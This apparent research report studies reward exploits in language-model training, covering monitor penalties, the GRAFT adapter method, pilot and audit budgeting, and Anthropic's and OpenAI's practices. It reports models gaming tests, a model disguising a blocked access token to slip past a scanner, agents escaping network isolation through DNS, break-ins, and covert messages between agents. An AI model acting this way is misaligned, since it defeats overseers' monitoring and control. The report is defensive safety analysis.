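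Another option is to leave the loophole open and penalise the policy whenever a monitor detects an exploit, but the policy may then switch to exploits that the monitor misses.

Ward and colleagues showed this happening in the arithmetic game with Qwen3-8B. After fine-tuning on examples, a few of which contained exploits, the model exploited the test in 4.7% of rollouts. In 2.0% it replaced the test with one that always passed, and in 1.6% it removed the rule that each number must be used exactly once. The monitor could detect only the always-passing tests. With a penalty for those tests, the model stopped using them but removed the rule in about 26% of rollouts. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference.

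The developer in this experiment would have seen a rising reward and no exploits. When Ward and colleagues picked the best of the ordinary training runs using only what such a developer could measure, they got a penalised model that exploited the test in 28% of rollouts. However, they chose environments and monitors where penalties fail, and didn't measure how often penalties fail in practice. A penalty is less risky when the monitor covers every known form of the exploit and a held-out check can reveal new ones.

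### GRAFT: confining exploits to removable parameters

GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning) is the method Hu and colleagues proposed for using a monitor without penalties. Ward and colleagues describe and test it in full in their October 2026 paper.

They freeze the original model and add two small sets of neurons, called adapters, to every layer. The "retain" adapter should learn the task, and the "forget" adapter should absorb the exploits. For Qwen3-8B, the two together add about 0.7% to the number of parameters. Each training step works as follows:

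1. The policy produces rollouts with both adapters switched on, and the grader rewards them as usual.
2. The monitor flags the exploits it recognises, without changing their reward.
3. Unflagged rollouts update both adapters.
4. Flagged rollouts update only the forget adapter, with double strength.
5. The model also trains on a small number of "anchor" rollouts with only the retain adapter switched on, preferably in an environment without loopholes.

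At the end of training, the developer deletes the forget adapter.

The doubling in step 4 makes up for the missing update to the retain adapter. Without the doubling, flagged exploits would be reinforced less than other rollouts, and the monitor would act as a hidden penalty that the policy could learn to avoid.

GRAFT also changes how GRPO calculates advantages. Suppose a group of 16 rollouts contains four flagged exploits that pass, four honest passes and eight failures. GRPO would give each pass an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. The retain adapter doesn't learn from the flagged exploits, so the advantages it trains on would add up to −4, and training would mostly make its own answers less likely. GRAFT instead subtracts the average reward of the 12 unflagged rollouts. An honest pass then gets +1.33 and a failure −0.67, which add up to zero across the 12.

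In the arithmetic game, the model with both adapters replaced the test in up to 38% of rollouts. After Ward and colleagues deleted the forget adapter, the combined rate of all exploits was 1.6%, below the starting model's 4.7%. The model's solve rate was also about 16 percentage points higher than the starting model's in a version of the game that can't be exploited. When they ignored the monitor and let every rollout update both adapters, deleting one still left an exploit rate of about 22%, so the low rate depended on separating the updates as well as deleting parameters.

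The exploits that the monitor couldn't see never became common, even with both adapters on, probably because the policy was already earning full reward from the exploit it had learned and could gain little from another. Ward and colleagues suggest two further explanations, though their evidence for both is limited. The forget adapter may make all exploits less surprising to the model, so that an undetected one causes a smaller update, or it may absorb most of that update itself.

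The experiment with command-line transcripts also used GRAFT. When a prompt told the finished model to look for exploits, it used none on 99 test tasks, while the untrained model used them on about 30%. By the rule of three, the finished model's true exploit rate could still be as high as 3%. Without that prompt, GRAFT had no clear advantage over several other methods.

GRAFT can fail in several ways. If the policy produces nothing but exploits, the retain adapter has no honest rollouts to learn from. This happened in one version of a sorting task, where a penalty worked slightly better. The forget adapter may also learn useful skills, which the developer then deletes. And if the exploits visible to the monitor have too little in common with the hidden ones, the retain adapter can learn the hidden ones. In a toy addition task, the final model exploited its reward about 60% of the time when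 the visible and hidden exploits were swapped.

The reinforcement learning experiments used models of up to 8 billion parameters, tasks with a single reply, and simple rules as monitors. They don't show how GRAFT would work with a language model as the monitor, with long agentic tasks, or in a run that trains all the weights.

GRAFT can't replace a rollback once the original weights have learned an exploit, because deleting an adapter leaves those weights unchanged. A developer could add the adapters after returning to a clean checkpoint and use the discarded rollouts to build the monitor. Audits of the new run should measure the exploit rate with the forget adapter off, to predict how the finished model will behave, and with it on, to see how often the policy is exploiting its environments during training. The second rate matters for containment and for anything else that uses the policy's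 output.

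## Spending a fixed budget on pilots and audits

Reviews, samples, pilots and audits share one compute budget. Which of them predicts the most per unit of compute depends on what the planner needs to predict. The planner may need to predict which exploits will appear in the main run (naming), which of several recipes carries more risk (ranking), or the step at which an exploit reaches onset (dating).

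### Naming, ranking and dating

Sampling the starting model gives good evidence of which exploits are likely to emerge, and it uses less of the budget than other good sources. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths problems with a language model as the grader. Such graders sometimes accept worthless answers, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". Before training, they measured how often the starting model produced each of 14 kinds of worthless answer and how often the grader accepted it. Multiplying the two rates by the number of rollouts per step gives the exposure, which is the expected number of rewarded exploits per step. With 256 rollouts per step, an answer that the model gives 4% of the time and the grader accepts 60% of the time has an exposure of about 6.

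Exploits took hold in 12 of the main runs, and in each run the first to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. Ranking exploits by the grader's acceptance rate alone would have identified the first exploit in six of those runs, and ranking them by the model's own tendencies alone would have identified it in only two. The sample used 4,000 rollouts, about 5% of the number in one training run.

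A sample that small was enough only because Lyu and colleagues had first fine-tuned the model to produce the exploits. Before that, 19 of 174,760 rollouts contained one, so a sample of 4,000 would have had about a 65% chance of containing none. Exposure also identifies only the first exploit. In four runs, the grader accepted the runner-up answer more often than the winner, and in three of these the runner-up had replaced the winner by step 300.

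The same sample can't rank recipes that differ only in task order or learning rate, because they share a starting model and so get identical scores. Ranking them takes training runs, and the simulator that Deng and colleagues fitted to ten small runs ranked them better than five real runs of each recipe did. By Prime Intellect's figures, a small run for a keyword experiment cost $0.64 and took half an hour. But a run like that shows only how a setting affects exploits in general, not which exploits will emerge in a particular main run.

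Exposure also roughly predicts when an exploit will emerge. In the main runs, each exploit had earned between 234 and 804 rewards before onset, so halving the exposure roughly doubled the wait. For later runs, Lyu and colleagues recorded a predicted range of steps for onset in advance, and all nine onsets of exploits they had correctly named fell within it. But six of the nine came early, at 62% to 73% of the central prediction. For a central prediction of step 300, that would mean onset between about steps 186 and 219.

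When an exploit needs a skill the model hasn't yet learned, the planner has no starting rate for predicting when it will emerge and must rely on later checkpoints, which may give little notice. After Beigi and colleagues repaired two of a model's three exploits, the model's ability to explain the third rose only 12 to 17 steps before it began using that exploit more. Audits 50 steps apart would have a 30% chance of falling within a 15-step warning period.

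### When a measure is worth its cost

The planner should keep spending on a measure while

q × L > C + F + D

Here q is the chance that the result changes a decision, and L is the loss avoided when it does. C is the compute, F is the expected loss from false alarms, and D is the loss from delay.

Pilots and audits are usually less likely to change a decision than to find an exploit. For example, a pilot doesn't change the decision if it only finds a flaw that the review had already found.

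False alarms mainly waste staff time. When Rajan had a model attack coding tasks without showing it the correct fix, 31% of the "exploits" that passed the tests were the correct fix. Repairs can also be faulty, as 62% of the tests that a model wrote to block exploits also rejected the correct solution. Rajan notes that the maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its tasks, about 50 minutes per task.

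The delay caused by a pilot or audit can be a greater burden than the compute it uses. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in 2026, and kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller runs. Anthropic froze changes to its production environments for about a month. Pilots cause more delay than samples because a pilot's steps have to run one after another, while a developer can spread a sample over many machines at once. A long pilot with small batches may therefore hold up the main run for weeks while using little compute.

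### A worked example with 50 units

Suppose the main run takes 1,000 steps at one unit of compute each, and the planner has another 50 units for prevention. Every input here is invented except the relative cost of sampling. For the larger model in *MiMo-V2.6*, generating rollouts accounted for 43.8% of the cost of reinforcement learning, grading for 12.7% and training for 43.5%. A rollout that is generated and graded but not trained on therefore costs 56.5% as much as a training rollout. If one unit covers 2,560 training rollouts, it covers about 4,530 rollouts from a frozen model. Reinforcement learning for the larger MiMo model cost $2.6 million in total, so a 5% prevention budget would be $130,000.

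The main run divides its rollouts equally among 100 environments, which allow three exploits:

- The common exploit works everywhere. The starting model tries it once in 200 rollouts, and it reaches onset at step 100.
- The rare exploit works in one environment. The starting model tries it there once in 500 rollouts, or once in 50,000 overall, and it reaches onset at step 300.
- The late exploit needs a skill that the policy acquires after about 500 units of training. The policy then tries it once in 200 rollouts, and it reaches onset almost at once.

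Someone reading the rollouts recognises half of all appearances. Environment review finds half of the flaws that the starting model could exploit.

The figure for review is a guess, and the evidence is mixed. In three rounds of attacks on the same 49 tasks, Rajan's stronger attacker found 28 or 29 flawed tasks each time but 35 in total, so a single round misses about a fifth of the flawed tasks that even this attacker can find. Zarov and colleagues audited their environments before launch but still merged 305 fixes during the run. Repeated rounds of attack and repair can do much better. Rajan reports that Zeng and colleagues' method cut the success rate of Claude Opus 5's attacks on one benchmark from 69.9% to 12.1%.

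The table compares one long pilot with a four-way split of the same budget.

| Measure | Units | Common | Rare | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One long pilot**, all environments | 50 | over 99.9% | 72% | 0% |
| **Split:** environment review | 5 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Sampling the starting model | 10 | over 99.9% | 36% | 0% |
| Three pilots on the same 20 environments | 15 | over 99.9% | 17% | 0% |
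| All three of these together | 30 | over 99.9% | 74% | 0% |
| 20 checkpoint audits | 20 | after onset | after onset | after onset |

The long pilot draws 128,000 rollouts, 1,280 of them in the environment with the rare exploit. A reader recognises the exploit in one rollout per 1,000 there, so the chance of catching it is 1 − 0.999^1,280, or 72%. The three small pilots would have an 85% chance if their 20 environments included the flawed one, but that happens only a fifth of the time, so their overall chance is 17%. The planner also can't assume that the other 80 environments would behave like those 20. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* covered 21 games and found that a model's tendency to exploit one setting did not predict its behaviour in another.

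Before the main run starts, the two plans are about equally good at catching the common and rare exploits, and neither catches the late one.

### Why early tests miss the late exploit

Rollouts sampled from the starting model cannot contain the late exploit, because it requires a skill that takes 500 units of training to learn. The long pilot provides only 50 units, and splitting them among several seeds gives each policy even less training.

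EleutherAI saw something similar while fine-tuning a model on other types of exploit. It sampled 64 attempts on each of 62 problems that allowed four of the more complicated types. The model used none of these four at the first three checkpoints tested, even though every prompt contained a hint. At the last checkpoint, it used them in 44% of attempts.

Catching the late exploit therefore requires a model that already has the skill. Audits can examine such a model once the main run passes step 500. To find the exploit earlier, the planner has to start a pilot from a stronger model or have that model try to exploit the environments during review. However, a developer training its most capable model may not have a stronger one. A clean result from a stronger model is also weak evidence, because that model may honestly solve a task that the policy would exploit.

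### What each plan loses

With audits every 50 steps, the developer finds an exploit 25 steps after onset on average. It discards those steps and 25 more as a margin, and the cluster sits idle for the equivalent of 50 units during the repair. Each exploit that reaches the main run therefore wastes 100 units on average. Without audits, the developer finds the exploit only at the end of the run and loses everything since onset, plus the same 50 units of idle time. Each audit also has a 5% chance of a false alarm that delays the run by 10 units, which adds 10 units on average over 20 audits.

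Under the four-way split, the expected loss is 136 units: 100 from the late exploit, 26 from the 26% chance of missing the rare one, and 10 from false alarms. The table gives the expected loss for five plans, excluding the 50-unit budget, first under these assumptions and then with one assumption changed at a time. The last plan drops the small pilots and spends their 15 units on more sampling.

| Assumption changed | Long pilot | Audits only | Pilot (30) and audits (20) | Four-way split | Split without pilots |
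|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 606 | 280 | 156 | 136 | 126 |
| The rare exploit is ten times rarer | 726 | 280 | 203 | 156 | 155 |
| Review finds nothing | 606 | 280 | 156 | 163 | 142 |
| Training triples the rare exploit's appearances in pilots | 554 | 280 | 120 | 135 | 126 |
| Each repair takes 350 units of waiting | 906 | 1,180 | 596 | 515 | 474 |
| The late exploit's skill takes 25 units of training | 208 | 280 | 56 | 136 | 126 |
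| Audits can't detect the late exploit | 606 | 745 | 606 | 586 | 576 |

The long pilot does badly mainly because it leaves no budget for audits. Moving 20 of its units to audits cuts the loss from 606 to 156, while different ways of spending the other 30 change the loss by only 30 units.

The ranking depends most on how much training it takes to acquire the skill. If 25 units were enough, a 30-unit pilot would reveal the late exploit before the main run, and combining that pilot with audits would be the best plan by far. A planner who expects new skills to emerge early should therefore favour one longer pilot over several short ones.

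If repairs take longer, the audits-only plan ranks last because all three exploits reach the main run. If the audits can't detect the late exploit, the plans that include them lose nearly all their advantage over the long pilot. Testing the audit on known exploits is therefore more useful than adding a twenty-first audit.

The third change, in which training triples how often the rare exploit appears during a pilot, puts the pilot with audits narrowly ahead. Tripling is near the top of the range Lyu and colleagues saw, since their winning exploits earned rewards before onset at 1.2 to 3.4 times the rate expected from the starting model. If appearances only doubled, the split without pilots would stay ahead, at 126 against 132.

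### Applying the rule to the next unit

Once audits are in place, catching an exploit before the run saves 100 units, rather than the 550 or 750 it would save if nobody would otherwise notice until the end. This limits how much the planner should spend beforehand.

Suppose the planner has paid for the review and the audits. The first unit of sampling is clearly worthwhile, because it will almost certainly reveal the common exploit if the review missed it. It also has about a 2.2% chance of catching a rare exploit that the review missed, which is worth 2.2 units. Each further unit adds less, and after about 18 units, the next would save less than it costs. The planner should stop there and leave 7 of the 50 units unspent.

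The three small pilots fail this test if their only purpose is to identify exploits. In the four-way split, they have about a 5% chance of catching the rare exploit when both review and sampling miss it. That saves about 5 units on average, but the pilots use 15, plus any delay. They would break even if they also had a 10% chance of leading the planner to a recipe that avoids one 100-unit interruption. Pilots are therefore a good use of compute only when the planner still has a recipe to choose.

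If repairs took 350 units of waiting, each exploit caught beforehand would save 400 units, and sampling would be worthwhile up to about 49 units. The planner would then have good reason to ask for a larger budget.

Continuous monitoring may need its own budget. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it covers. In the example, generating rollouts uses about 438 units, so monitoring all of them at that rate would take about 88 units, more than the whole prevention budget. But OpenAI's system monitors for security breaches as well as other misbehaviour, and a simple detector for known exploits should use far less compute.

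| Option | What it reveals | Main cost | Blind spot | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment review | Flaws in graders, even ones the policy seldom exploits | Staff time for false alarms and repairs | Flaws beyond the attacker's skill | Strong that it finds real flaws, weak on what share it finds |
| Sampling the starting model | Known exploits the policy already tries, and which will probably take hold first | Generating and grading rollouts | New skills and later takeovers | Moderate: right in 12 of 12 runs, but with one small model and planted exploits |
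| Several seeded pilots on a subset | How much onset varies, and which recipe is riskier | Training compute and delay | Environments left out, and later stages of training | Moderate: many repeated runs, all with small models |
| Simulator fitted to small runs | The ranking of recipes, and the median onset of a known exploit | Reference runs and a very large initial sample | Unknown exploits and unseen tasks | Moderate: eight recipes with one loophole |
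| One long pilot on the full mix | Exploits that training amplifies early | Most of the budget, and a long delay | Skills acquired after it ends | Weak: experiments on long pilots mostly forecast capability |
| Pilot from a stronger model | Exploits that need skills the policy still lacks | More compute per rollout | Tasks that the stronger model solves honestly | Weak: inferred from tests with stronger attackers |
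| Checkpoint audits | What the policy does now, including with new skills | Sampling, false alarms and discarded training | Exploits that also pass the held-out check | Strong that they find exploits, weak on the best interval |

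## What developers do and why they differ

Anthropic and OpenAI each published an account in August 2026 of how they check their reinforcement learning runs. The accounts show that Anthropic has worked mostly on finding and repairing flawed environments, while OpenAI has worked mostly on monitoring the policy and being able to stop it. Neither account gives a pilot budget, an audit interval or an exploit rate that would stop a run, so a planner can't copy a schedule from them.

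### Anthropic's environment review

Anthropic noticed only late in training that Claude Sonnet 3.7 tended to exploit rewards, and it has been building tools to monitor what its models learn in training ever since. It started with a few classifiers and expanded to an automated review of all its environments, before and during training. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than this system could vet them, and a person had to rule on each one the system flagged.

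Suppose, with invented numbers, that teams build 200 environments a week, the automated review flags 15% of them, and reviewers can settle 20 flags a week. The backlog grows by ten a week and reaches 120 environments after 12 weeks. If the teams stop building for four weeks, the reviewers can settle 80 of them. When building resumes, the backlog grows again unless the reviewers get faster or fewer new environments are flagged. If the flagged share fell to 10%, the backlog would hold steady.

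Anthropic froze changes to its production environments for about a month from April 2026, both because of the backlog and because it had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought. It traced the accidental training to several misconfigurations, and the search exposed other faults in code that had accumulated over time.

During the month, Anthropic rebuilt the shared code so that every reward and environment had to follow an agreed specification, while the people who had built the environments tested and repaired them. The flagged environments, over 10% of the production mix, went back into training only once they were fixed. That figure is a share of environments, so the share of training rollouts that came from the flawed ones could be far higher or lower.

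At Anthropic, some flawed environments stayed in training because reviewers dismissed correct flags as false alarms. The company doesn't say how often this happened. It is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and expects to work more closely with environment owners to make the flags more accurate.

After the security-test incidents it disclosed in July, Anthropic also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. For evaluations, it built a classifier that blocks a model's attempt to escape its test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It modified the training version so that models would have no incentive to evade the classifier. A rollout that ends early usually earns nothing, so the unmodified classifier could have acted as a penalty. By the end of August, most training had resumed, but some high-risk environments still needed a manual review or an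 updated classifier.

### OpenAI's held run and its monitors

In August 2026, OpenAI put a large training run on hold before starting it. It first wanted to use smaller-scale training and evaluations to assess the model's behaviour, test its safeguards and gather more evidence that the model was aligned, meaning that it does what its developers intend. This is close to making a main run wait for its pilots, but OpenAI did not say how large the smaller runs were or what result would allow the large run to start.

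OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, describes resuming frontier training with stronger defences. It is unclear whether the resumed training includes the run put on hold in August.

OpenAI used its separate two-week pause in reinforcement learning to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. Until then, it had mainly monitored frontier training runs and internal use of frontier models, and had left some runs with tools unmonitored. OpenAI now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools for any model at least as capable as Sol, one of its 2026 models.

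In OpenAI's monitoring system, classifiers read the model's activations at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators that use progressively more compute. The company's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers before a person responds. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors, though this varies a lot between workloads. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI won't bill customers for it.

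Checking rollouts in layers saves compute. Suppose investigating a rollout takes half as much compute as generating it. Investigating every rollout would then add 50% to the compute used for generation. If a first layer adds 2% and flags a tenth of the rollouts for investigation, the total added is 7%. The drawback is that nobody investigates the rollouts the first layer doesn't flag.

The investigators look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. A policy that hard-codes test answers may do none of these, so this kind of monitoring doesn't amount to an audit for reward exploits. OpenAI deals with exploits mainly by improving its reward models and training against behaviour that takes advantage of weak graders.

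### The 30-minute rule in practice

OpenAI allows up to 30 minutes to issue an alert after its monitors flag a concern. Once a highest-priority alert is issued, its teams have another 30 minutes to rule out a real breach. A model could therefore keep running for an hour even if everyone follows the rule.

日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that on 20 September, an OpenAI agent training on a search task used a gap in the settings for DNS, which translates internet names into addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitors detected this within 15 minutes, and a person started checking three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the job after two and a half hours.

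Detection and the first human response were fast, and almost all the delay came afterwards. If the alert had the highest priority, the teams missed their deadline by about two hours. Technical problems may have caused some of the delay, since an OpenAI kill switch failed that month. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

### The September guidelines

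During that pause, OpenAI published its guidelines for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI treats a full safety case as something to build towards, and was still putting the guidelines into practice in September. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, gives the details:

- The training team writes the safety case, and someone outside that team writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in it. The training team has to respond.
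- Senior leaders review the case, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run.
- If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the affected run pauses automatically.
- Agents find and repair flawed training environments.
- If a new problem could invalidate the safety case, a prepared plan pauses all the runs it affects.

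OpenAI also wants to be able to identify everything a misaligned model was used for, such as generating data or grading, according to IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026). A developer needs records of these uses after a rollback too.

Individual vetoes make it much easier to stop a run. Suppose three leaders each have a 50% chance of recognising a fatal flaw, and their judgements are independent. At least one will veto the flawed run 87.5% of the time, while a majority vote would stop it 50% of the time. If each leader also wrongly objects to 5% of sound runs, individual vetoes block 14% of sound runs, compared with under 1% for a majority vote. In practice their judgements won't be independent, because all three read the same safety case. The dissenting report may therefore help more than a third veto, because it gives the leaders evidence that the training team left out.

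The automatic pause covers alerts that nobody acknowledges, but it doesn't help when someone acknowledges an alert and wrongly dismisses it, as Anthropic's reviewers did. The guidelines also call for monitors with high recall, meaning they miss few real cases. Such monitors usually raise more false alarms, which makes careless dismissals more likely.

### OpenAI's position in November

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. As 日本時事新聞 reports, OpenAI doesn't think it can yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research. It therefore depends mainly on containment and monitoring at that stage.

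Frontier training now runs without internet access. If monitors detect that a model has reached the internet anyway, the job stops automatically. A central system called Control Room can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the servers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function. If Control Room goes down, frontier research jobs stop producing output.

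Offline training also prevents some reward exploits. For example, the coding policy that Zarov and colleagues audited couldn't have fetched published fixes from GitHub offline. But a policy can still hard-code answers, overwrite a test or flatter a grader without a connection. The 35-second halt helps with those exploits only after an audit has found one.

### Developers that publish more figures

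Some developers' technical reports are more useful to a planner than either August account. Zarov and colleagues gave an audit interval and counted their repairs, Xiaomi reported an exploit rate for its final run, and Alibaba's Qwen Team described exploits that appeared late in training. Prime Intellect's onset figures come from its keyword experiments, so readers can learn little from them about how its customers check their runs.

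Google and Meta, along with Anthropic and OpenAI, have taken part in an outside assessment by METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the risk of AI agents escaping their developers' control inside the four companies. Taking part shows some willingness to be examined, but an assessment of this kind doesn't show how a company pilots or audits its training.

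A developer that has published nothing on the subject may still run pilots and audits. Anthropic's account of its April freeze came out on 31 August, at least four months after the freeze began.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. Of the report's several lines of evidence, the one based on how the models were trained is among the weakest, since Anthropic concludes only that the training is "somewhat unlikely" to have produced such misalignment. The report also lists as a limitation that a model's capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, which applies equally to small pilots.

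In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm was low. They thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. They found Anthropic's report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

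For someone assessing a training plan, the reasons for judging the risk low matter more than the judgment itself. If the risk is low because models have limited capability, a year without a catastrophe is weak evidence that environment reviews and monitors work, and it will become less reassuring as models improve.

The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was fairly light. They worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report and couldn't inspect the training environments or logs. That version included examples omitted from the public one, which made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

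Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Its comments before publication led to minor changes in wording and method but not in the conclusions. Later in October, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to a different critic, Nathan Calvin, about the company's wider record. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei listed safety measures that had been commercially costly, including strong biological safeguards. His reply addressed Anthropic's willingness to bear costs, but not whether its methods would detect misalignment.

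### Practices adopted after a failure

Many of the practices above followed something going wrong.

| Practice | Developer | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools to monitor exploits in training | Anthropic | Late discovery of exploits in Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
| A common specification and recertification | Anthropic | Review backlog and accidental training on the chain of thought |
| Stricter criteria for dismissing flags | Anthropic | Reviewers dismissed correct flags |
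| Escape classifier in high-risk training environments | Anthropic | Models broke into real systems during security tests |
| Evaluations based on real failures, and monitoring of whole sessions | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in internal use that earlier evaluations had missed |
| Frontier training without internet access | OpenAI | The Hugging Face break-in |
| Two further independent blocks on internet access | OpenAI | The DNS incident in September |

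The model that misbehaved in internal use had been trained by OpenAI to work alone for very long periods. It once tried to recover other systems' private solutions from an evaluation server. When a scanner blocked its access token, it split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them later. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that each step could look acceptable on its own, so the company paused access and built a monitor that reads the whole session.

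OpenAI then replayed situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity.

During a security evaluation in July, OpenAI's models bypassed controls and broke into part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Agents that were supposed to be isolated also left messages for each other on an internal software server. If rollouts in training can do the same, a rollout that finds an exploit can pass it to others before the next training step. In that case, the standard calculation for rare exploits no longer holds, because it assumes that rollouts are independent.

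Anthropic's first search for break-ins missed the transcripts of a fourth incident. Anthropic found them only in August, while assembling material for METR, an outside evaluator. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) dates the incident to January, so it had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

### What may explain the differences

Incidents explain the timing of many changes, but not why the two companies started with different practices. Anthropic froze its environments in April, before anyone had found the break-ins. After July, the companies became more alike, as both paused some training and extended monitoring to environments that had lacked it.

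OpenAI's August post names the Hugging Face break-in as one of two developments that made the work more urgent, but the company told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune (2026). The other development was a forecast about Astra, an upcoming model. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out critical hacking ability in Astra, and its own framework had committed it to pausing development at that level.

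Anthropic cites the pace of environment production as one cause of its freeze. OpenAI may have had the same problem, but this is an inference from its plan to have agents repair environments, which suggests that it has too many for people to check without help.

The companies also emphasise different causes of harm. Anthropic states that flawed environments contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour, and its deliberately flawed training run supports this. A developer who believes this has good reason to spend heavily on repairing environments. OpenAI says alignment can't yet be relied on during research, which leads more naturally to spending on containment. These views are compatible, and each company does some of what the other emphasises, so they differ more in priorities than in principle.

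Trust in monitoring may also explain some of the difference, although this is an inference. A developer that expects its monitors to catch problems quickly can start a run before repairing every flaw. One whose reviewers have been dismissing correct flags has more reason to stop and repair its environments first. OpenAI's heavy investment in containment suggests it doesn't fully trust its monitors either.

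Both companies have acknowledged the drawbacks of delay. OpenAI reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new security requirements. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post, says OpenAI considers its pause a competitive disadvantage and argues that a developer holding back alone can lose ground. Anthropic had committed to pausing training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company dropped this commitment in February. Amodei has defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

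In August, Anthropic also maintained that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web. This is consistent with its April freeze, because a developer can freeze changes to its environments and keep training on the ones that pass review. Doing so is probably less disruptive than halting its largest run. Anthropic did slow product development that spring, when it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and its product teams paused most new features.

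The ability to rerun training could explain why OpenAI held back its largest run while Anthropic was willing to repair a run in progress. Anthropic could discard three days of Mythos Preview's training because it had a clean checkpoint to return to. A developer about to start its largest run may have far more to lose if it discovers an exploit late. Neither company's August account gives this reason, and outsiders can't test it without knowing how much each company loses when it discards a day of training.

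Some of the apparent difference may come from what each developer chooses to publish. In November, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Details of training environments and pilot runs would also help competitors, so Anthropic may withhold them for the same reason, though it has given that reason only for the November assessment.

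OpenAI's disclosure policy lets any employee propose an incident for publication, and an internal safety group settles any disagreement. But a pilot that finds a flaw before the main run doesn't produce an incident, so such policies make failures more visible than routine checks that worked. The public record therefore probably exaggerates how often developers adopt a practice only after something has gone wrong.
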